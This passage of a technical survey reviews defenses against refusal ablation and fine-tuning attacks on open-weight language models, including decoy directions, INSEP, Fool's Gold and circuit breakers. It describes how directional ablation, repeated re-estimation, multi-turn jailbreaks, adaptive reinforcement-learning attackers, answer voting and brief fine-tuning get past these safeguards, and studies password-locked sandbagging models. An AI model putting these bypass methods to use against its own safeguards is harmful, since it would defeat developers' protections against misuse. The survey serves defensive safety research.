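In Llama 2, training can move the refusal signal as well as spread it. After DeepRefusal training, removing the original model's refusal direction produced no harmful answers, but removing a direction measured on the trained model produced them 36.9% of the time. Part of the trained model's refusal evidently depended on a new direction, which the same measurement could find.

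The two methods also choose the direction differently. DeepRefusal uses a single direction measured before training. When Xie and colleagues instead gave each layer its own direction, or re-measured the direction during training, ablation succeeded more than 75% of the time. They found the re-measured directions unstable. ReFAT uses a separate direction for each layer and re-measures them during training, yet it still worked. The implementations differ in too many ways to say why.

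*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a third approach, which trains the model against a simulated ablation at the layer where ablation does the most damage. It can be added to other defenses, and it lowered the success of simple attacks by 10–20%. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that variants of ablation still succeeded 49–68% of the time. That is much worse than the headline results for ReFAT and DeepRefusal, but the test was stricter because Kuo and colleagues made many edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it.

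### Putting an explanation before the refusal

The simplest way to spread refusal is to change only the replies the model is trained to write. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is concentrated because refusals are short and nearly identical. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. The reply to a question about faking an email address for a phishing attack, for example, contains a neutral explanation of email spoofing, then a refusal, then an explanation of why phishing is wrong. They trained three models on these replies, mixed with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers.

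They then removed the refusal direction, measured separately on each model. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Original | Original, ablated | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 21% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93% | 15% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 14% | 100% | 97% |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by about a point. Ablation then did more damage to two of the trained models than to the originals. Llama 2's score fell from 46.4 to 41.8 and the smaller Qwen's from 59.6 to 54.4, and about one in ten of Llama 2's replies was no longer coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the model's general abilities. The larger Qwen is a counterexample, because ablation lowered its MMLU score by only half a point and it still refused 91% of the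 requests.

They also measured the distance between the average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. For the smaller Qwen, ablation shrank this distance by 38% in the original model and by 13% in the trained one. The removed direction therefore accounted for less of the difference in the trained model, as it would if training had spread the signal.

The signal may instead have moved to later tokens. An ordinary model's first word depends on whether it is about to refuse. The trained model opens with a neutral overview and refuses several sentences later, so a direction measured before the reply begins may miss much of what leads to the refusal. If so, the test overstates how widely the signal has spread.

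The "refusal" figures may also include replies that gave only the neutral overview, because a judge model sorted replies into safe and unsafe. The study has no comparison model trained on short refusals to the same prompts. In the DeepRefusal experiments, which partly fill that gap, ordinary refusal training left Llama 3 with an attack success rate of 83.5% under ablation, so more refusal training is probably not enough by itself.

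### Making the direction hard to measure

An attacker has to estimate the refusal direction before removing it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, interfere with that estimate by rewriting a few little-used MLP neurons and leaving the other weights alone. Each rewritten neuron reads $a$, the amount of the refusal direction present in its input. It then writes along a perpendicular decoy direction, by the amount

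$$s\,\beta\,a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

Here $s$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, and $\sigma$ rises from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for large positive ones. Doubling a large $a$ therefore roughly quadruples the decoy. Harmful prompts produce a large decoy and harmless ones a much smaller one, so the difference between the two averages points mostly along the decoy.

Suppose harmful prompts exceed harmless ones by 3 units along the refusal direction and 30 along the decoy. The measured direction is then about $(0.0995, 0.995)$. Removing it from the vector $(3, 0)$ leaves 2.97 units of refusal, but removing it from $(3, 30)$ leaves nothing, because that vector lies along the measured direction. A large decoy therefore protects refusal only if the two signals also vary separately, either from prompt to prompt or because an ablation in an earlier layer changes how strongly the decoy neurons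 respond.

This may be why random perpendicular decoys helped little, lowering the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues then simulated the attack and optimized the decoy directions to minimize how much the ablation changed the model's output. This lowered the rate to 1.8%. The optimization takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, while the trained defenses take hours.

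An attacker can get past the decoys by measuring repeatedly. After the first decoy is removed, comparing the averages again shows the next-largest difference, and eventually one of these differences includes refusal. The team simulated an attacker who kept re-estimating the direction on the defended model, and the success rate rose to 65%, even though this version had eight groups of decoy neurons designed to resist repeated attacks.

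More decoys help only up to a point, because the neurons can't write unlimited amounts without disturbing the model. If the decoys have a fixed total strength $B$, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, then spreading it evenly over $k$ directions gives each a strength of

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With four directions, each is half as strong as a single decoy would be. When the team tested four groups of neurons instead of one, an attack on one direction succeeded more often (27% instead of 10%), but an attack on sixteen directions succeeded less often (2% instead of 5%).

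INSEP, the defense that Brugere and colleagues proposed, removes the difference that the attacker measures instead of adding a larger one. For each layer, it projects harmful and harmless prompts onto the current refusal direction and computes

$$d = \frac{(\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{variance}_{\text{harmful}} + \text{variance}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

If the means are 6 apart and both variances are 1, then $d = 18$. If training brings the means to 1 apart, $d$ falls to 0.5. Including the variances prevents the model from lowering $d$ just by shrinking all its internal values. At every step, INSEP trains on the prompts that are still easiest to tell apart. It also trains the model to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests.

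A model can meet both demands because two groups with the same average can still be different. Suppose that along some axis, half the harmful prompts have the value 2, the other half have −2, and the harmless ones are near 0. Subtracting the averages would not reveal this axis because they match, but a block that responds to the value's size and ignores its sign can still separate the groups perfectly.

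After ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, the undefended model's replies had an average harm score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the INSEP version. An attack that removes several directions scored 0.08. MMLU scores were unchanged, and mistaken refusals rose by about one percentage point. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who re-optimizes the direction on the defended model, the kind that overcame the decoys. They also note that refusal may have several dimensions, and that their method hasn't been extended to collapse them jointly.

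### The same defenses in other teams' tests

Other teams have tested ReFAT more than any other method, and the results vary widely. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers under directional ablation. The last row gives an average harm score out of 100 instead, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Tested by | Undefended | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yu and colleagues | 53 | 10 |
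| Llama-3-8B | Muhamed and colleagues | 85 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Muhamed and colleagues | 91 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Yu and colleagues | 86 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | Muhamed and colleagues | 86 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Brugere and colleagues | 80 | 73 |

The side effects varied too. ReFAT's developers found that their Llama 3 model answered 98% of harmless requests that sound risky. Muhamed and colleagues tested a published ReFAT version of Llama 3 on similar requests, and it answered only 60%, compared with 95% for the original model. None of the defenses in this comparison held up under repeated re-estimation. ReFAT let through 60% of harmful requests at worst, slightly fewer than the decoys did, but the quality of its replies collapsed. Two other trained defenses reached 58% and 75%.

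A model can also score low on harm because it refuses almost everything. Latent adversarial training perturbs the residual stream in whatever way most encourages harmful answers, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 to 7%, but the model then answered only 21% of the harmless requests that sound risky. With the decoys, the figure was 92%.

Brugere and colleagues combined harm, coherence, directness, mistaken refusals and MMLU into one score between 0 and 1, and applied it to eight models under five attacks. INSEP averaged 0.80, training against the worst-layer ablation 0.56, and ReFAT 0.39. The undefended models averaged 0.47. By this measure ReFAT made the models worse overall, partly because it made other attacks work better on some of them. On Qwen2.5-7B, an attack that supplies the first words of the reply had a harm score of 0.10 against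 the original model and 0.53 against the ReFAT version.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards INSEP, because its developers designed the score and INSEP trains specifically against one of the five attacks. They also ran the rival defenses at their published settings, which may suit other models better. When they tuned several defenses on Qwen2.5-7B, the best rival scored 0.76, compared with 0.86 for INSEP at its default settings.

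### Corrupting the answers instead

Russinovich assumes the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. Fool's Gold trains the model to give fluent, confident answers that get something important wrong once refusal is gone. Before an attack, the model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones as usual.

The training simulates the ablation and has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate answers with one false critical detail. In the second, it generates its own answers under the simulated attack, a judge model checks them, and the training makes flawed answers more likely and usable ones less likely. In both stages, separate loss terms penalize changes to the unattacked model's behaviour.

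Russinovich tested eight models on chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the targets he had set in advance. After a fresh attack on each of these seven, 51–90% of answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, 27–84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defense. The undefended models already made many such errors (in 45% of answers for gpt-oss-20b), so the difference is more informative than the total.

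An attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. If the false details vary and the true ones recur, the attacker can identify the true ones by vote. With 64 answers per question, this method recovered a fully usable procedure for 8% of the tested prompts in Qwen3-14B, 25% in gemma-4-31B and 63% in Qwen3.5-27B. In Qwen3.5-27B, the defense makes any single answer unreliable but does little against an attacker who collects many answers.

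The defense made the models only modestly less helpful in normal use. Russinovich allowed a score for unhelpfulness on harmless requests to rise by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the largest Qwen model it rose by 0.085. The defense has no effect on jailbreaks that don't change the weights. It also fails if the developer has already released an undefended version of the same model. Wrong answers could create new hazards, because a procedure that fails isn't necessarily safe to attempt.

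### Does refusal have to be spread out?

Russinovich ran a smaller experiment that helps explain why refusal depends so heavily on one direction. He trained Qwen3-14B in two ways to print a harmless marker in response to certain prompts. After ordinary training, the model printed the marker 78% of the time, but only 0.1% of the time once he removed the refusal direction. When he removed the direction during training instead, the model printed the marker 0.6% of the time with the direction intact and almost 100% of the time with it removed.

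The marker had nothing to do with refusal, yet ordinary training made it depend on the refusal direction. Training probably builds on whatever signal already separates the relevant prompts from the rest. If refusal training works the same way, refusal relies on one direction because of how models are ordinarily trained, and different training conditions can change that.

Developers can also choose where in the network a behaviour sits. Muhamed and colleagues froze all the original weights and put their decoys into as little as one neuron per edited layer. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea while the rest of the network is still learning. The developer labels the training examples and decides which weights may learn from which examples. On example $x$, weight $\theta_i$ changes by

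$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the weight may learn from that example and 0 if it may not. If only one region of the network can learn from texts about a dangerous subject, deleting that region should remove most of what the model learned from them. Cloud and colleagues found that this worked for chosen kinds of knowledge in small language models.

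These models have the same residual connections as any other transformer, so the architecture allows a behaviour to spread across the network but doesn't force it to. The experiments dealt with knowledge, and refusal might be harder to confine because it depends on so much of what the model represents about a request. Confining refusal in an open-weight model would also help people who want to delete it. Confinement is more promising for dangerous knowledge, because a developer could delete that knowledge before release, and an attacker who removed refusal would then have less of it to reach.

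## How do circuit breakers and representation rerouting work, and how well do they hold against hostile prompts?

Even a model that refuses in many redundant ways is unprotected if an attack gets past all of them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) focused on what happens after refusal fails, rather than on refusal itself. They trained the model so that processing harmful text disrupts its internal states, and a harmful answer breaks down before it becomes useful. The method is named after the electrical switch that cuts the current when a circuit overloads.

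### Why target harmful states?

Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests, but it doesn't remove the internal states from which the model could write a harmful answer, so the model can still reach them if a jailbreak suppresses refusal. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by adding known attacks to the training examples. Zou and colleagues argue that it often fails against new attacks and makes models less capable.

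Zou and colleagues' approach relies on the fact that many prompts can lead to the same harmful answer. An attacker could disguise a request for a phishing email in countless ways, but every successful attempt ends with the model writing a phishing email. They assumed that the model's internal states while writing it don't depend on which attack was used. If so, developers only need examples of harmful outputs and don't have to anticipate every attack. A long answer also takes many steps, and the attack has to keep working through all of them.

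Zhao and colleagues later found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place, which supports part of this reasoning. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) nevertheless lists circuit breakers among the methods that treat refusal as the main safety-relevant representation. That description doesn't fit the method well, because the loss it applies to harmful text doesn't involve refusal.

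### The training, step by step

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which the team generated with an uncensored language model. They removed examples that closely resembled requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they used for testing. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound risky.

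Llama 3 needed two adjustments because it already refused most harmful requests. First, the team gave it harmful answers without the requests that would normally come before them, to produce the states that occur once refusal has failed. This lowered the average success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Second, they added refusals to the retain set. Leaving these out lowered the attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

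The original weights stay frozen, and training changes the model only through low-rank adapters. Each adapter is a pair of small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product adds a correction to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter contains only about 131,000, because $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Zou and colleagues put adapters on all the weight matrices in layers 0 to 20. Both models they used, Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B, have 32 layers, so the last 11 layers didn't change.

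At each training step, the same text goes through the frozen original model and the model with adapters. Write $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ for the two models' stream vectors at the same layer and token. On harmful text, the loss is

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h_{\text{old}} \cdot h_{\text{new}}}{\lVert h_{\text{old}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}\rVert}\right)$$

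Zou and colleagues' representation rerouting uses a loss that is 1 if the state vectors of the original model and the model being trained point the same way, and falls to zero once they are perpendicular.

| New state | Cosine with the old state | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Moving from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 3)$ barely lowers the loss, because the new vector still points in much the same direction. Turning the vector through a right angle reduces the loss to zero, and turning it further has no added effect. The vector's length doesn't affect the loss, so $(8, -6)$ would also give a loss of zero.

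In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the vectors perpendicular to the old state fill a space of 4,095 dimensions, and the loss is the same for all of them. Training therefore doesn't steer the model toward an apology, and an interrupted answer often turns into meaningless text. Zou and colleagues suggest that a future version could send harmful states to a refusal direction instead.

Losses that specify a destination for the harmful states did worse than the cosine loss. Training failed to converge on Llama 3 when the loss pulled those states toward one fixed random vector. Using a new random vector with positive entries at each step worked, but attacks still succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

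On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the old and new states:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

This penalizes any change, including a change in length. The two losses have weights that shift during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

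The team used $\alpha = 10$ and 150 steps for Llama 3. The rerouting weight therefore falls from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the retain weight rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. The retain weight preserves the harmless states, so little holds them in place early in training, as the harmful states move away. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, on the tokens of both the request and the answer. They then gave the retrained Llama 3 the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its states with those of the original model. The states diverged sharply from layer 10 onward, before the model generated any text. The retrained model's state vectors were also often much longer, although the loss doesn't control their length. The last 11 layers therefore receive inputs unlike any they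 processed in training, which probably explains why the output becomes incoherent.

### What the loss covers and what it can miss

The loss applies at layer 20 to the tokens of both the request and the answer, so it covers every path from the earlier layers to the later ones. Circuit breakers therefore don't depend on finding the heads or neurons that produce harmful text, because anything those parts add in the first 20 layers reaches the later layers only through states that the training has changed.

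But the loss trains the model to change those states only on text like the circuit-breaker set, and to keep them as they were on text like the retain set. If a hostile prompt leads to a harmful answer through states that look harmless, nothing in the loss requires the model to reroute them. All paths pass through the point where rerouting happens, but the model reroutes only the states that training taught it to recognize.

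Zou and colleagues tested this dependence by training a separate version of Llama 3 on each of six categories of harm. Each version resisted requests in its own category well. Its resistance to requests in the other categories depended largely on how close they were to its training data, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

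A perpendicular state can also still contain the old information. Suppose the old state is $(10, 1)$ and the new one is $(-0.1, 1)$. Their dot product is $-1 + 1 = 0$, so the loss is zero, but the second coordinate hasn't changed. If that coordinate held the harmful content, later layers could still use it. Real residual streams have thousands of coordinates, so training can bring the loss to zero in many ways without removing all the information used to produce a harmful answer.

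### The results in 2024

In the original tests, rerouting sharply reduced harmful answers from both models. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for some of the ten tests.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting | Mistral-7B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| Optimized suffix | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Request reworded by another model | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
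| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Attacker steers the residual stream | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

The two tests just above the average are the most relevant to the team's reasoning. They cover attackers who supply the start of a reply, which skips the point where the model would normally refuse, and attackers who steer the residual stream, which can suppress the refusal signal directly. Both attacks worked more than 70% of the time on the original models and less than 9% after rerouting, as expected from a defense that doesn't rely on refusal.

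The rerouted models lost little of their ability. On a conversation test scored out of 10, Llama 3 went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53. An adversarially trained version of Mistral scored 6.00. That version resisted optimized suffixes, the attack it had trained against, slightly better than the rerouted model did, but its average attack success rate was 31.7%. When Llama 3 acted as an agent that could call functions such as sending an email, rerouting cut the share of harmful requests it carried out from 58% to 8%.

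Zou and colleagues also tested how much protection they could get by reading the states instead of changing them. They trained a small classifier on the same two sets of text and stopped the reply if it flagged any token's state as harmful. Over five tests, this cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. On Mistral, the rate fell from 80.6% to 14.3% with the classifier and 11.2% with rerouting. So the states behind harmful text are quite easy to recognize under these attacks, though none of the attackers tried to fool the classifier.

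Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original circuit breakers paper had overestimated robustness to attacks on the input embeddings, the vectors that tokens become before the first layer. A better attack raised the success rate from 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral to 100% on both.

### Harmful answers at the end of a conversation

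The 2024 tests used single prompts. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested the released Llama 3 circuit-breaker model with conversations that start innocently and move toward a harmful goal in small steps. They chose ten goals that the model refused when asked directly and ran 20 automated attacks of up to ten turns for each. An automated scorer rated 54.2% of the attacks successful.

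This result isn't directly comparable with the 3.8% average from the original tests, because the requests and the scorer were different. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the scorer didn't always match their definition of success. But Llama 3 without circuit breakers did only slightly worse under the same attacks, so rerouting added little protection against them.

To find out why, they studied five successful conversations they had written by hand. They kept the text of the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. They measured the answer's states at layer 20, one of the two layers where Zou and colleagues had applied the rerouting loss. A classifier trained on the circuit-breaker and retain sets labelled each token's state as harmful or benign. On new single-turn examples, it was right 99.9% of the time.

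As the researchers included more of the conversation, the classifier labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The number usually dropped sharply once they added one earlier exchange. With the full conversation included, the answer's states were closer to those of the retain set. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the states moved back toward the harmful group, even though the answer was identical.

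The internal states that accompany a harmful answer depend on how the model got there, because attention brings information from the whole conversation into each token's vector. This is a problem for circuit breakers, which rely on the assumption that these states are similar however the model is prompted. A training set of harmful answers to direct requests doesn't cover the states that accompany the same answers at the end of a gradual conversation.

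The classifier was trained only on single-turn text, so some of the change might come from the conversation's length rather than its apparent harmlessness. The turn structure doesn't seem to matter much, since presenting the whole conversation as one long user message gave nearly the same results. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat their account as a possible explanation, and five conversations aren't enough to confirm or reject it.

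Later variants of rerouting seem to do better on this kind of attack. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, tested X-Boundary, which uses modified versions of the circuit-breaker losses, on Llama-3.1-8B. X-Boundary reduced the share of attacks that worked on the first attempt from 62.1% to 18.1%.

### Attacks that learn from the defended model

Testing a defense against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is, because the attacks are not adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) therefore tested defenses with adaptive attacks. Against circuit breakers, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests.

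In another adaptive test, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) trained a language model to write hostile prompts. The attacker could read only the target's replies. After each round, a judge model scored the replies for harm, and the attacker learned to prefer prompts whose replies had scored higher. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on 40 harmful requests that the attacker hadn't trained on. "Best older attack" is the highest rate that any of the seven comparison attacks achieved.

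| Version of the model | Best older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 72% | 80% |
| Circuit breakers | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers and a separate detector | 20% | 57% |
| Latent adversarial training | 38% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 45% | 53% |

Without the separate detector, circuit breakers did best of the three trained defenses against the older attacks and worst against the new one. With only 40 requests, the gaps between defenses under the new attack are too small to rank them. But the change from 25% to 72% is large, and a developer who ran only the older attacks would get a misleading ranking.

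These rates are for a persistent attacker, since the study allowed 512 attempts per request and counted the request as answered if any attempt worked. If each attempt had an independent 0.25% chance of success, at least one of the 512 would succeed about 72% of the time. A model can therefore have a high rate in this test and still resist nearly every individual prompt.

So many attempts also give the judge many chances to make a mistake. When a team member read samples of the replies the judge had marked as harmful, the estimated success rates fell, especially for circuit breakers. The new attack still did considerably better than the older ones after this correction. Replies that begin harmfully and then break down may be particularly hard for an automated judge to score, although the study didn't test that explanation.

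Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreaks, provide a simple way to put these results on one scale. If an attack succeeds at rate $a$ on the original model and $a_d$ on the defended one, the defense success rate is

$$\frac{a - a_d}{a}$$

This gives 90% for Llama 3 and 87% for Mistral, using the averages in the 2024 paper. X-Boundary reached 71% in the multi-turn benchmark. The figure is only 10% for circuit breakers under the attack that learned from the defended model. The tests differ in their requests, judges and number of attempts, so the values aren't directly comparable. Even so, circuit breakers offer strong protection against attacks that developers prepared without reference to them, and little against an attacker who can keep adjusting.

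### Garbled answers to harmless questions

A defence can also score well because the model no longer gives usable answers. The 2024 paper partly accounted for this by testing 500 ordinary user requests and counting garbled replies as refusals. Rerouting raised the rate of refusals, including garbled replies, from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral.

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained circuit breakers from scratch on Llama 3 and Mistral to compare them with their own defense. They tested the models on 1,320 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 gave garbled replies to 77.1% of these requests and Mistral to 22.1%, while the original models gave none.

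Common measures would have missed most of this damage. Llama 3's refusal rate on the same harmless requests fell from 66.0% to 17.4%. That would normally count as an improvement, but many of the refusals had evidently turned into gibberish. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by only 1.6 points, because rerouting left ordinary questions nearly untouched and disrupted harmless ones that sounded dangerous. Multi-turn attacks showed the opposite error, with harmful answers producing internal states that looked benign.

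The retrained models resisted adversarial suffixes that other researchers' tools had optimized on 19 different models. The suffixes worked 1.0% of the time on the retrained Mistral, compared with about a third of the time on the original. They never worked on the retrained Llama 3, but this is weak evidence that retraining helped, because they worked only about 1% of the time on the original Llama 3.

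The 77.1% figure may not apply to the circuit-breaker model that Zou and colleagues released. Wertheizer and colleagues used different training data and applied the loss at layers 18 to 30 instead of layers 10 and 20. They were also comparing circuit breakers with their own competing method, which produced no garbled replies in this test. The result is good evidence that rerouting can cause this kind of damage, but weaker evidence of how often it occurs in the released model.

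### Does rerouting erase a capability or put it behind a gate?

The successful multi-turn attacks suggest that rerouting leaves the capability to write harmful answers in place and only blocks the model's access to it in certain states, since no prompt could bring back a capability that had been erased. Testing this directly requires a capability that researchers can switch on and off.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained a password-locked model, which answered multiple-choice science questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password. They then added rerouting to disrupt the model's states whenever the password was missing.

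With the password, the rerouted model's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of its ceiling, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the adapter was still active, so the adapter can't have erased the capability. Removing the adapter restored the plain lock, but this is weaker evidence that rerouting works as a gate. It follows almost automatically from the design, because an adapter adds a correction to weights that stay frozen. A password and a gradual conversation may bypass the rerouting for the same reason, if both put the model in states that the rerouting loss left unchanged.

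The password also makes the capability easier to preserve, because it marks a group of inputs on which the model should still answer correctly. Ordinary circuit breakers have no such group for harmful text, so they might destroy more. The study shows only that rerouting can preserve a capability.

A gate can still be hard to force open. Le and colleagues tried to unlock the models without the password by editing their internal states. They measured the direction $v$ that separates unlocked from locked states, then set the stream's component along $v$ to its usual unlocked value $t$:

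$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v + t\,v$$

Directional ablation is the special case where $t = 0$, which often isn't enough to restore the correct answers. In one small Qwen model, the locked states were at $-28$ along $v$ and the unlocked ones at $+68$, and the correct answers returned only once the value along $v$ passed a threshold well above zero.

They measured success as the share of the lost accuracy that the edit recovered. On the plain lock, the edit recovered 99%. For a model that gets 20% of questions right when locked and 90% when unlocked, that would mean raising accuracy from 20% to 89.3%. On the rerouted model, the same edit recovered −11%, which in this example would mean lowering accuracy from 20% to about 12%.

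More elaborate repairs also failed. The researchers fitted a linear map from the disrupted states to the unlocked ones. It reproduced the unlocked states closely, with an error of only 0.01 along the direction that controls the lock, but recovered at most 2% of the gap. They attribute this to the adapter acting again in every layer of every pass, so that later layers undo earlier repairs. The same thing happened in the three-block example when an edit came too early. The map may also have restored what the unlocked states have in common while losing the details of each question, which an average error wouldn't reveal.

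The edit scored much higher on a rerouted model that another team had released, recovering 89% of the gap as measured by the scores of the answer options. When the model wrote freely, its text was often incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the recovery to 35%. On a released model with a plain lock, the same edit left the text fully coherent. Scoring only one token can therefore miss the main effect of rerouting, which is to disrupt the text that follows.

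Le and colleagues limit their conclusion to edits that stay the same for every input. They note that attacks on the input embeddings, which adjust to each request, get past circuit breakers. An attacker may therefore find a separate way around rerouting for each harmful request, even if it is hard to build one repair that reverses it for every input.

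## Do rerouting defenses survive further training of the weights?

The edits that failed against rerouting changed a model's internal states but not its weights. Someone who has downloaded a model can also fine-tune it by training it further on new examples. Training automatically determines which weights to change, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the defense works.

### How fine-tuning differs from ablation

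An ablation removes parts that a researcher has picked. Fine-tuning measures how each weight affects the loss $L$ and changes all of them together:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient reaches a weight through every path from that weight to the output, so a signal's ability to bypass one block does not protect it from further training.

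Redundancy that absorbs a deletion can even speed fine-tuning up. Take the earlier example of three blocks that each add 2 units along the refusal direction, in a model that refuses if the total exceeds 3. Suppose that training on harmful answers pushes down the total, $T = w_1 + w_2 + w_3$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{dL}{dT}$$

for every block, so all three writes shrink by the same amount. If each step takes 0.1 from each write, the total falls by 0.3 per step and the model stops refusing after 10 steps. If one block wrote all 6 units, it would take 30. Real training changes weights and not writes, so the step counts mean little, but spreading refusal over more parts clearly needn't slow fine-tuning down. A dormant backup doesn't escape either, because once it switches on, later steps lower its output too.

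### Reopening a gate or teaching something new

Fine-tuning can bring out harmful answers either by undoing whatever blocks knowledge the model still has or by teaching it knowledge it never learned. The first should take far fewer examples, and those examples needn't contain the knowledge.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how quickly suppressed knowledge comes back. They used eight methods to suppress dual-use biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B, then ran five attacks that change the prompt and six that change internal states or weights. They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that serves as a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge and on which guessing scores 25%. The table shows results for four of the methods. RMU pushes the model's internal states on the unwanted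 subject toward a random vector, and the other two methods not yet introduced are described below.

| Method | Score before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

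Rerouting gave the best balance of suppression and usefulness, and prompts barely changed its score. Tampering then restored 40 of the 44 points that rerouting had removed. With at most 16 steps and 128 examples, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points for every method that left the model useful. A model can't learn much biology from 128 short texts, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is better evidence that rerouting works as a gate than the password experiment by Le and colleagues, because nobody had built a way to restore the knowledge into these models.

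### Defenses designed for fine-tuning

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers mainly against hostile prompts. Two other methods from 2024 took aim at fine-tuning itself.

*Representation Noising* (2024) trains the states behind harmful answers to look like random noise, so that later training has little information from which to recover those answers. The method hardly changed the abilities of Llama-2-7B, whose MMLU score went from 0.46 to 0.45. It didn't make the model any safer against prompt-based attacks, and the paper presents it as a supplement to other defenses.

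Tamper-resistant training, or TAR, rehearses the attack. In simplified form, its loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta')$$

where $\theta'$ is the model after a few steps of simulated fine-tuning and $R$ is small if the simulated attacker made little progress. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested it against 24 to 26 different fine-tuning attacks per subject, usually of 500 steps, and it resisted a wide range of them. It did less well against some attacks that trained only small adapters and some whose learning rates differed from those in the rehearsals.

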